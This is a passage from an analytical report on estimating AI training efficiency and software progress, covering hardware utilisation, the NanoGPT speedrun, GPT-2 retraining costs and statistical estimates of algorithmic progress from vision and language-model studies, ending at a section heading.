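Because the chips have to wait for one another, small delays on single machines also add up. The programming language Python occasionally pauses to clear unused memory, and these pauses came at different times on different machines. Reflection switched off the automatic clean-up and made every machine clear its unused memory at the same time, once every 50 steps.

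Utilisation figures usually leave out the time lost to breakdowns. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Reflection spent 77% of a 21.9-day run on useful training, but the run included 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other things. Each restart took roughly an hour, mostly because the chips were slow to return to full speed.

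*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) accounts for this by dividing a run's operations by both its utilisation and its share of useful time. Reflection's average utilisation was 18%, including the slow restarts. Multiplying that by the 77% of time that was useful gives about 14%, so the company paid for roughly seven operations of peak capacity for each one that trained the model.

### Reported utilisation and its ceiling

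The table combines figures from Meta and Reflection with a list from a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of that comment, so the rows that rely on it (all but Llama 3.1 and Beam) deserve some caution.

| Model or system | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
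| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | About 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39%, relative to the 16-bit peak |
| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | 6,144 B300s | 21% at full speed |

Despite Beam's low utilization, each of its chips achieved about 470 trillion FLOP/s, 21% of a peak of 2,250 trillion, compared with about 405 trillion for Meta's H100s. Peak speed rose by a factor of 2.3 between the two runs, while achieved speed rose by a factor of less than 1.2. Part of the gap probably comes from Beam's mixture-of-experts design, which uses under 5% of the model's parameters for each token and so requires more communication per operation.

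Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so even a developer at 21% can gain a factor of 4.8 at most. By the best figure in the table, utilisation rose from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, an average growth rate of 13% a year. At that rate it would reach 100% in about five more years, and the gains would stop.

Software's contribution also depends on the starting point. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, guesses that tuning could make a hastily written first version 20 times as fast. The forum comment, replying to an earlier version of the essay, puts the gain at about 2 times because reported utilisation has varied by less than that. Both could be right, since a first attempt on new hardware may run at a few percent of peak, but developers fix most of its problems before starting a large run.

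### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a more direct comparison between savings in operations and other gains. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as quickly as possible. The starting code, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. By 2026 the total speed-up was about 30-fold.

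Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, asked two AI coding tools, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record from its published files, then compared the fall in FLOP with the fall in training time. Over the whole contest, gains from sources other than fewer operations made training only about 1.1 times faster. On a log scale, that is about 3% of a 30-fold speed-up.

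The contest is a poor guide to how much speed came from systems software before 2024, though. Karpathy's starting code already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so contestants had little left to improve in that area.

The factor of 1.1 is also a net figure. Installing a newer version of PyTorch made the contest code 9% faster, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. Contestants also moved the output layer to FP8, so either the other software gains were tiny, or some new designs needed fewer operations but ran at lower utilisation. A 10% error in the FLOP estimates could erase or double the gain.

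Gundlach finds that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, or about 28-fold over the seven years from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, to 2026. This rate is based on the assumption that the starting code represents the methods of 2019. Contestants achieved the 28-fold saving in around two years, but partly by adopting techniques that other researchers had already published.

The rate may not apply to large models. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, says some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale, and Gundlach finds slightly bigger gains in smaller models. Some of the improvement may come from tuning settings for this one model and target. Gundlach also had Claude assign each record to a single category, and architecture changes were the largest category. He checked a sample and found the labels reasonable, but many records combined several changes. The 1.1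 and 1.6 figures do not depend on those labels.

### What made GPT-2 cheaper to retrain

To estimate the gains before 2024, Gundlach compared two costs of training the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters). OpenAI's run in 2019 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000, and Karpathy matched the model in 2024 for $672. Willison (2026) reproduces the calculation behind the lower 2019 figure, which multiplies 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips by 168 hours and $8 per chip-hour.

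Gundlach divides $50,000 by the gain in hardware price-performance and by a threefold saving in operations, which he attributes to better training text and fewer repetitions of it. The remaining factor is his estimate of the contribution from better utilisation and other software gains.

For hardware, he takes 420 trillion FLOP/s at $8 an hour for a TPU v3 device and 1,979 trillion at $3.44 an hour for an H100, so an operation on the H100 costs about one eleventh as much. The text of his article rounds the ratio to 10, but he needs 11 to get his residual of 2.25. However, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion as the H100's peak in FP8 and 989 trillion as its peak in BF16. Using the BF16 figure halves the hardware gain and doubles the residual.

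| Factor | With 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | With 989 trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 11× | 5.5× |
| Fewer operations | 3× | 3× |
| Residual, starting from $50,000 | 2.25× | 4.5× |
| Residual, starting from $43,000 | 1.9× | 3.9× |
| Log share of the residual, from $50,000 | 19% | 35% |

One can check the larger residual by calculating the utilisation it implies. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained on 100 billion tokens, which would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Over 168 hours, 32 devices at 420 trillion FLOP/s could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run would have used only 11% of peak. Karpathy's run used up to 30 billion tokens and about 195 H100-hours, which implies about 39%. Karpathy's figure is normal, but OpenAI's is low, given that Nvidia reached 30% on one chip in the same year.

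The 2019 cost may be too high. Karpathy's calculation uses a price of $8 an hour per chip, while Gundlach uses the same price per device. If each device held four chips, the run cost about $11,000 at 44% utilisation, which leaves no residual.

The number of times OpenAI repeated its training text is also uncertain. Gundlach assumes ten passes, partly because 20 would push his residual below 1. With the 16-bit peak, 20 passes would still leave a residual of about 2. He warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the residual could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

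A later comparison does little to narrow the range. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, which is 600 times less than the 2019 estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* splits the 600 into factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 8 for data and 2.5 for systems software, but presents these as guesses that fit the total.

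### Software that makes larger runs possible

According to Gundlach, only some systems software makes a given model cheaper to train, but much of it allows developers to train larger models. This would explain why developers keep investing in it even if it has saved so little. A cost ratio for GPT-2 misses the benefit of training larger models because GPT-2 is small enough to train on one modern chip.

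Llama 3.1 405B is far too big for one chip. Even if it fitted, a single H100 at 41% utilisation would take about 3,000 years to do the training run's computation. Meta also trained the model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, standard attention would produce a score matrix of about 34 gigabytes for each head, so the matrices for two heads would nearly fill an H100's memory. FlashAttention's memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

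Systems software can improve a lot while utilisation stays the same. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a company running at 60% utilisation buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer communicating. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, making the larger cluster 1.5 times as productive. Comparing the first run with the last shows only more chips at the same utilisation. Multiplying the growth in chips by a further 1.5 for software would count the gain twice.

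Nobody knows how much of the growth that the identity assigns to the number of chips is due to the engineers who made those chips work together. Measuring this hidden contribution would require running a large modern cluster with software from 2019, and no developer has a reason to pay for that.

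## Software progress estimated from models of 2012 to 2023

Later work starts from the estimates of software progress in three studies of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimate that the training compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year on one image-recognition task, 2.5 a year across image classifiers, and roughly 3 a year for language models. The last two figures come from statistical fits with wide margins of error, and the language-model estimate could be several times too high if one of its assumptions is wrong.

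### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown set a fixed performance threshold and looked for the designs that reached it with the least compute. The threshold was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million images for training. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that score.

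AlexNet took 90 passes over the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, so the saving was

$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44$$

A 44-fold fall over seven years means that the compute requirement halved about every 16 months. (The 25-fold figure in their estimate of effective compute covers only the years to 2018.)

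| Design | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1.0× |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The results depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. With enough training, VGG-11 and ResNet-50 both become more accurate than AlexNet, but they are large models that use a lot of compute per image. VGG-11 therefore needs more training compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and ResNet-50 needs only 2.2 times less. If the threshold were ResNet-50's final accuracy of about 93%, the saving would be infinite, because AlexNet would never reach that accuracy.

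Researchers start counting from the first model that reaches the threshold, because savings measured from an earlier model would be infinite. Hernandez and Brown did this for ResNet-50's accuracy and found that the compute needed fell tenfold over four years, halving every 17 months. This is reassuringly close to the 16-month estimate, but both counts start after the breakthrough that made the threshold reachable. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such breakthroughs could be worth a factor of 100 or more, which is one reason they thought their estimate was too low. Progress was faster in English-to-French translation, where the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

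The measured savings also depend on details of the training runs. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Many of the newer designs crossed the threshold just when a preset schedule cut the learning rate. Smoothing that schedule often raised their measured savings by a factor of two to four but barely changed their final accuracy.

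### Fitting one formula to all the models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how fast compute requirements fell at different accuracy thresholds. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model's best guess is right. AlexNet scores about 63%.

| Accuracy threshold | Halving time | Fall in compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
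| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The estimated rate of progress rises as the threshold approaches the best accuracy achieved so far, because older designs need enormous amounts of compute to reach such a threshold, if they can reach it at all. The last row is useless as a measure of general progress.

Their alternative was to fit a single formula to many models at once, using an extended version of a dataset of 124 ImageNet models. They took each model's results from its original paper and left out later re-implementations. In the formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data:

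$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(c) \times \sigma(d), \qquad c = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $t$ is the number of years since 2012. The expression for $d$ has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. A model with too few images or too little compute scores badly, however much it has of the other.

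The rate of progress follows from comparing two ways of raising $c$. Waiting a year for better methods adds $\alpha_{\text{year}}$, and multiplying compute by a factor $F$ adds $\alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln F$. The two have the same effect when

$$\ln F = \frac{\alpha_{\text{year}}}{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}$$

The fitted values are 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of progress had the same effect as using about 2.8 times as much compute. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This corresponds to a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 10. They found no clear trend in how efficiently models used data.

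This method averages over thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes two drawbacks. The method requires a lot of data, which is rarely available, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Erdil and Besiroglu had so few data points relative to the number of parameters that they had to use prior assumptions to rule out unrealistic values. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they could not measure changes in it.

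Their rate is much faster than the earlier one. Differences in the choice of models and in the compute estimates probably account for more of the gap than the two explanations they offer. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold, but in their own table, progress at a threshold close to AlexNet's is still about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown found. The second is that old designs benefit from modern software libraries when researchers retrain them, but faster libraries mostly save time, and both studies mainly count operations.

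### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The results cover the Penn Treebank text collection and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The fit required each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which they had for 231 models. They used at most three models from each paper, which left about 180.

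They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, with its $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, and assume that better software works like a larger model and a larger dataset. Each year, a parameter does the work of more parameters did before, and a token the work of more tokens:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are constant growth rates. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives the formula for the fit:

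$$L = E + A\left(N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}\right)^{-\alpha} + B\left(D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}\right)^{-\beta}$$

For a model and dataset of fixed size, the second term shrinks each year at a rate $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and the third at a rate $\beta_{\text{year}}$. The fit estimates these rates along with the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As in the vision study, dividing each rate by its exponent gives the growth in efficiency, $g_N = \alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha$ and $g_D = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$.

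Since training compute is about $6ND$, effective compute is

$$6\, N_{\text{eff}}\, D_{\text{eff}} = 6ND \times e^{(g_N + g_D)(Y - Y_0)}$$

Software progress in compute is therefore the sum of the two rates, $g_C = g_N + g_D$. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months with no extra operations.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula. They tested each variant by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant gives each of the three sets of text its own $A$ and $B$ but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. It also omits the irreducible loss $E$, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in loss.

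In the paper's preprint, this variant gives a doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute, or a factor of $2^{12/8.4} \approx 2.7$ per year. At that rate, a developer in 2023 would have needed about 37% of the compute that the same result took in 2022.

The estimate of total software progress is more reliable than its split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency. The published fit attributes almost all of the progress to data efficiency. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameter efficiency, while the combined rate changed much less. Even a reliable figure for data efficiency would not show whether developers had found better text or better ways of learning from the same text.

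### Why the published intervals differ

The same study is cited with doubling times of 5 to 14 months, doubling times of 2 to 22 months, and growth of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The table lists the estimates behind these intervals. "Pooled" means that Ho and colleagues combined the results of several variants of the formula. The yearly factors are converted from the doubling times.

| Version | Variants of the formula | Doubling time | Interval | Growth a year |
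|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Preprint | Best ten, pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9× (1.6–256) |
| NeurIPS conference | Preferred | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 | 3.9× (2.1–12) |
| NeurIPS conference | Pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0× (1.4–133) |

The preprint's summary reports the interval for the preferred variant alone, rounded to 5 to 14 months. It answers how much the result could vary if this formula is the right one. The conference summary reports about 2 to 22 months, which matches the pooled estimate and so includes doubt about the formula itself. (The conference paper calls this a 90% interval in some places and a 95% interval in another.)

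Epoch AI later restated the result as a factor of 3 per year, with a range of 1.5 to 64. These are the conference figures converted to yearly factors, since $2^{12/22} \approx 1.5$ and $2^{12/2} = 64$. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data, but pooling seems to have mattered more, because the preprint's pooled interval was already very wide. Epoch AI also says that a bug in the study's code had little effect on the numbers.

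The fast end of these ranges is not credible, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of it too. They extrapolate the pooled estimate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 and get 14.4 doublings, or about a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed. Over the same period, a doubling time of 1.7 months would give a reduction of more than 10¹⁹-fold, and one of 22.5 months would give only 28-fold. Extremely fast rates can arise because the method divides by an exponent, which is close to zero when a resample of the data makes loss almost independent of size.

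They checked their central estimate in several ways. In one, they calculated how much a doubling of compute lowers the loss when parameters and data grow in the best proportion, and then how long software progress took to lower the loss by the same amount. The result, 8.6 months, is almost identical to the simpler formula's. This confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence, because both calculations use the same fitted constants.

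As another check, Ho and colleagues again used a fixed performance threshold, selecting models that performed about as well as Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and measuring how their training compute fell over time. It halved every 11.7 months, or every 16.6 months when ALiBi was the reference model. These halving times correspond to gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year. Both are slower than the main estimate but lie inside the pooled interval, and each depends on a handful of models.

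They also tested whether the pace of progress changed by fitting one rate before a chosen year and another after it. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020 showed only small differences. The dataset was too small to detect a modest acceleration.

The study estimates the effect of one invention, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Adding a term for it to the fit gives transformers about 5.4% less loss than other designs of the same size, date and training data. Other designs would need about 9.6 times the compute to match that loss, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, so the transformer is worth about two years of average progress.

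### Separating software from scale

Newer language models tend to be both larger and better designed, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two effects hard to separate. If every developer had increased compute by the same factor each year, attributing all of the improvement to scale would fit the data as well as attributing it all to software. The two effects can only be separated using models that depart from the trend, such as small models from later years. The sample includes many of these, since its training compute varies by more than eight orders of magnitude.

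That comparison works only if small and large models from the same date have equally good software. The formula assumes they do, because it makes software efficiency depend only on the date. But a leading company and a university group that publish in the same month may use very different methods.

Random differences between developers would only add noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they are probably not random, because developers decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work. He uses a simplified version of the formula, with only the data term and no irreducible loss:

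$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

The last term is the addition. $\varepsilon$ measures how far a developer's software is above or below the average for its date. The fit has no information about it, and the error can go in either direction:

- Developers with better software may also have larger datasets, because both require good engineers. The fit then credits the data with gains that came from software, and it underestimates software progress.
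- Developers with better software may use less data, because they can already beat their competitors without it. The fit then makes data look less useful than it is, and it overestimates software progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the study's actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on his assumption about how much developers differ, so he advises against taking the exact numbers seriously.

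His evidence that the study overestimates progress comes from the exponent $\beta$. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed and vary only the scale, but Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Doubling the data cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 23% if the exponent is 0.37, but by only 3% if it is 0.04. Because the rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate this way would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the yearly factor from 2.7 to about 1.1.

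Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different formulas. The formula used for the experiments included a term for irreducible loss and the preferred fit did not, so that fit's exponent has to describe how slowly the total loss falls, including the part that no amount of data can remove. Kaplan and colleagues also left out this term, and they too found a small exponent, 0.05 for compute.

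Whitfill's equations also suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. When a fit underestimates the effect of growing datasets, it counts the rest of that effect as progress over time, so $\beta$ is too low and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is too high. His simulation results imply that the datasets in the study grew about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, selection strong enough to lower the estimate of $\beta$ from 0.37 to 0.04 would mean that software had been getting worse every year.

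But the same calculation also makes the estimate look more fragile. Selection that halved $\beta$ could produce all of the measured progress in data efficiency, even if there had been no real progress. The ninefold figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error, which could still be large. The transformer estimate is similarly sensitive. With the slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a 5.4% reduction in loss is equivalent to about 3 times the compute, rather than 9.6 times.

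Epoch AI accepts that the objection is "potentially quite devastating" but still thinks software progress has been several-fold per year, because different methods give similar answers. Whitfill points out that the same problem affects almost every estimate based on models that developers chose to train. Several methods could therefore share the same error, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. He recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which something unrelated to software quality changed how much compute developers used.

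A comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about the vision study, argues that software progress itself depends on compute, because researchers find better methods by running many experiments. The compute measured for a final training run does not include those experiments. On this view, even an accurate historical rate would not show how fast software would improve if the supply of compute stopped growing.

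### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that a year of software progress saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs, which Ho and colleagues doubt. They calculate that switching from the scaling rules of Kaplan and colleagues to those behind Chinchilla cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four, depending on model size. Older designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, can be more efficient than the transformer in small runs.

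They tried to allow for this by letting the exponents change over time. Those variants predicted the results almost as well as the preferred model, accounting for 88% to 91% of the variation. The historical data therefore cannot show whether software reduced the compute needed for every run by the same factor or helped large runs more. Researchers have since tested this question with experiments.

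The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation from many smaller differences between models of different sizes. Ho and colleagues did not see a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They point out that early researchers probably never trained models large enough for such a saving to appear, but they also say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one.

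### What perplexity leaves out

All of the language-model estimates are based on models' perplexity on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. New methods may produce larger or smaller gains in writing code or solving mathematical problems than these tests indicate.

Changes in how models are tested could also look like progress. Papers differ in how the text is prepared and split into tokens, and in how much earlier text the model is given for each prediction. If researchers gradually adopted more favourable set-ups, measured perplexity would fall even if the models did not improve. Ho and colleagues excluded non-standard tests and found similar results when they varied several of these details. They think the remaining improvements are too large for changes in testing to explain.

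The estimate covers only pretraining. It leaves out post-training and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step, which can greatly improve its answers without lowering its perplexity on Wikipedia, so the rate could understate progress in what models can do. Tests of capabilities would capture some of those gains, but they can overstate progress if developers tune their models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI considers this a reason to be only slightly more sceptical about fast progress, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

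## Software progress estimated from models since 2023

Newer studies use models from 2023 to 2025 and mostly find faster software progress than older ones. Their central estimates of how much the training compute for a given capability falls each year range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because the data are sparse and partly because the studies measure different things. The highest estimates describe how little compute developers need to match a capability that somebody else has already reached.

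### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The older language-model estimates relied on perplexity and left out post-training. Newer studies use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics, science and coding. Benchmark scores reflect at least some of the gains from post-training.

A single benchmark rarely covers more than a year or two of progress. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

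$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

As in the vision study, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

This fit uses no information about dates or compute. A second step relates each model's capability to its training compute $F$:

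$$C = k \ln F + q$$

The constant $k$ is the gain from more compute with the same software, and $q$ is the quality of the software. If $q$ rises by $\Delta q$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta q/k}$.

To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. Their estimates of $k$ averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

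The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, is 1.05 units. Closing it with GPT-4's software would have taken $e^{1.05/0.168}$, or about 500, times as much compute as GPT-4 used. Epoch's rough estimates imply that GPT-5 used only about 5 times as much, so better software must have accounted for the remaining factor of about 100 over 29 months, or a factor of roughly 7 per year.

All of this depends heavily on $k$, which comes from only four models in each generation.

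| Models used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Fall in compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. As with the exponents in the older studies, a low $k$ makes software progress look faster. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The last row probably understates software progress, because larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the gains from software are counted as gains from compute. Yet when Ho and colleagues fitted compute and release date together, they estimated software progress at 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40.

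Software progress was also estimated from the models with the best software at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. The result was a 9× gain per year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

Analysts can also use fixed score thresholds, as Hernandez and Brown did. For each threshold, they draw a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress.

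MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.) The median of its lines gives 16 times a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The paper's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

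Very few models determine each line, as these examples show.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |

The line for a score of 55 is easy to reproduce. The second model came out 48 days after the first and used about 27% less compute, so the first used 1.37 times as much as the second. Projecting that ratio over a full year gives

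$$1.37^{\,365/48} \approx 11$$

Estimates of training compute are often wrong by more than 27%, so an error in either figure could produce the whole result. A line fitted to more models is not always much more reliable. Removing one of the three models used for the score of 10 lowers the estimated rate from 70-fold to 1.2-fold, and removing another raises it to 10 million-fold.

The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less estimated compute. The difference arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the performance it got, not because training methods improved that much in a week. Leaving out this one line lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25, while the median stays at 16.

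Epoch AI gives an even stranger example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. If that were a monthly trend, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, each year.

Ho and colleagues used the same method and got estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The estimated fall in required compute was 300-fold a year for models with capabilities between 1.3 and 1.6, but 10-fold for those between 1.4 and 1.7. Such a small change in the group of models shouldn't affect the result that much, so the individual slopes aren't very reliable. The medians are more stable, and are well above 3 times a year in both studies.

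### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI measures what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model that developers could train on a given budget. A government needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon smaller developers will be able to copy today's best models, while anyone forecasting new capabilities needs the frontier rate.

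Catching up is probably easier because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know which methods worked, and can train on the leader's outputs. Any compute the leader wasted also counts toward the follower's measured progress. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are often cited as models that used a lot of compute for their performance, but excluding both lowers MIRI's weighted average only from 57 to 44 and does not change the median.

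Missing data could also make the compute needed at the starting point look too high, and progress therefore too fast. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but the line omits it because it has no compute estimate. Omitting a later model that matched the others with very little compute would instead make progress look too slow.

Software progress at the frontier can be measured as how much capability would rise with no increase in compute. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, better software adds about 0.3 units a year, while the actual frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which fits the growth measured in frontier training runs. Their more direct comparisons of models with similar compute gave 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4.

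This formula, like the 2024 study's, assumes that software saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, so it combines the two kinds of progress into one number. Ho and colleagues had too few frontier models at different levels of compute to test this assumption.

### The gain from reasoning models

Epoch AI explains GPT-5's smaller training run by a tenfold saving from reasoning methods. It lists an estimate of the same size by Ho and Berg (2025) for early reasoning models on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

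A one-time 10-fold gain averages a factor of 2.5 a year over two and a half years, which is about the period MIRI's data cover. If the gain had affected all of MIRI's lines evenly, removing it would reduce the median from 16 to about 6. The real effect is probably smaller because several lines begin after reasoning models appeared. Still, a large one-time gain in a short series can look like much faster steady progress.

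Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But the change came some months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't fully explain it. The test for such changes is also unreliable. On simulated data with a steady trend, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Intelligence Index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. Using the higher score makes the training run look more efficient, though some of the improvement comes from computation done each time the model answers a question.

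Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the same trade-off between training compute and running cost. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the larger Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to run on the index because it writes many more tokens for each answer.

### Training compute that the counts leave out

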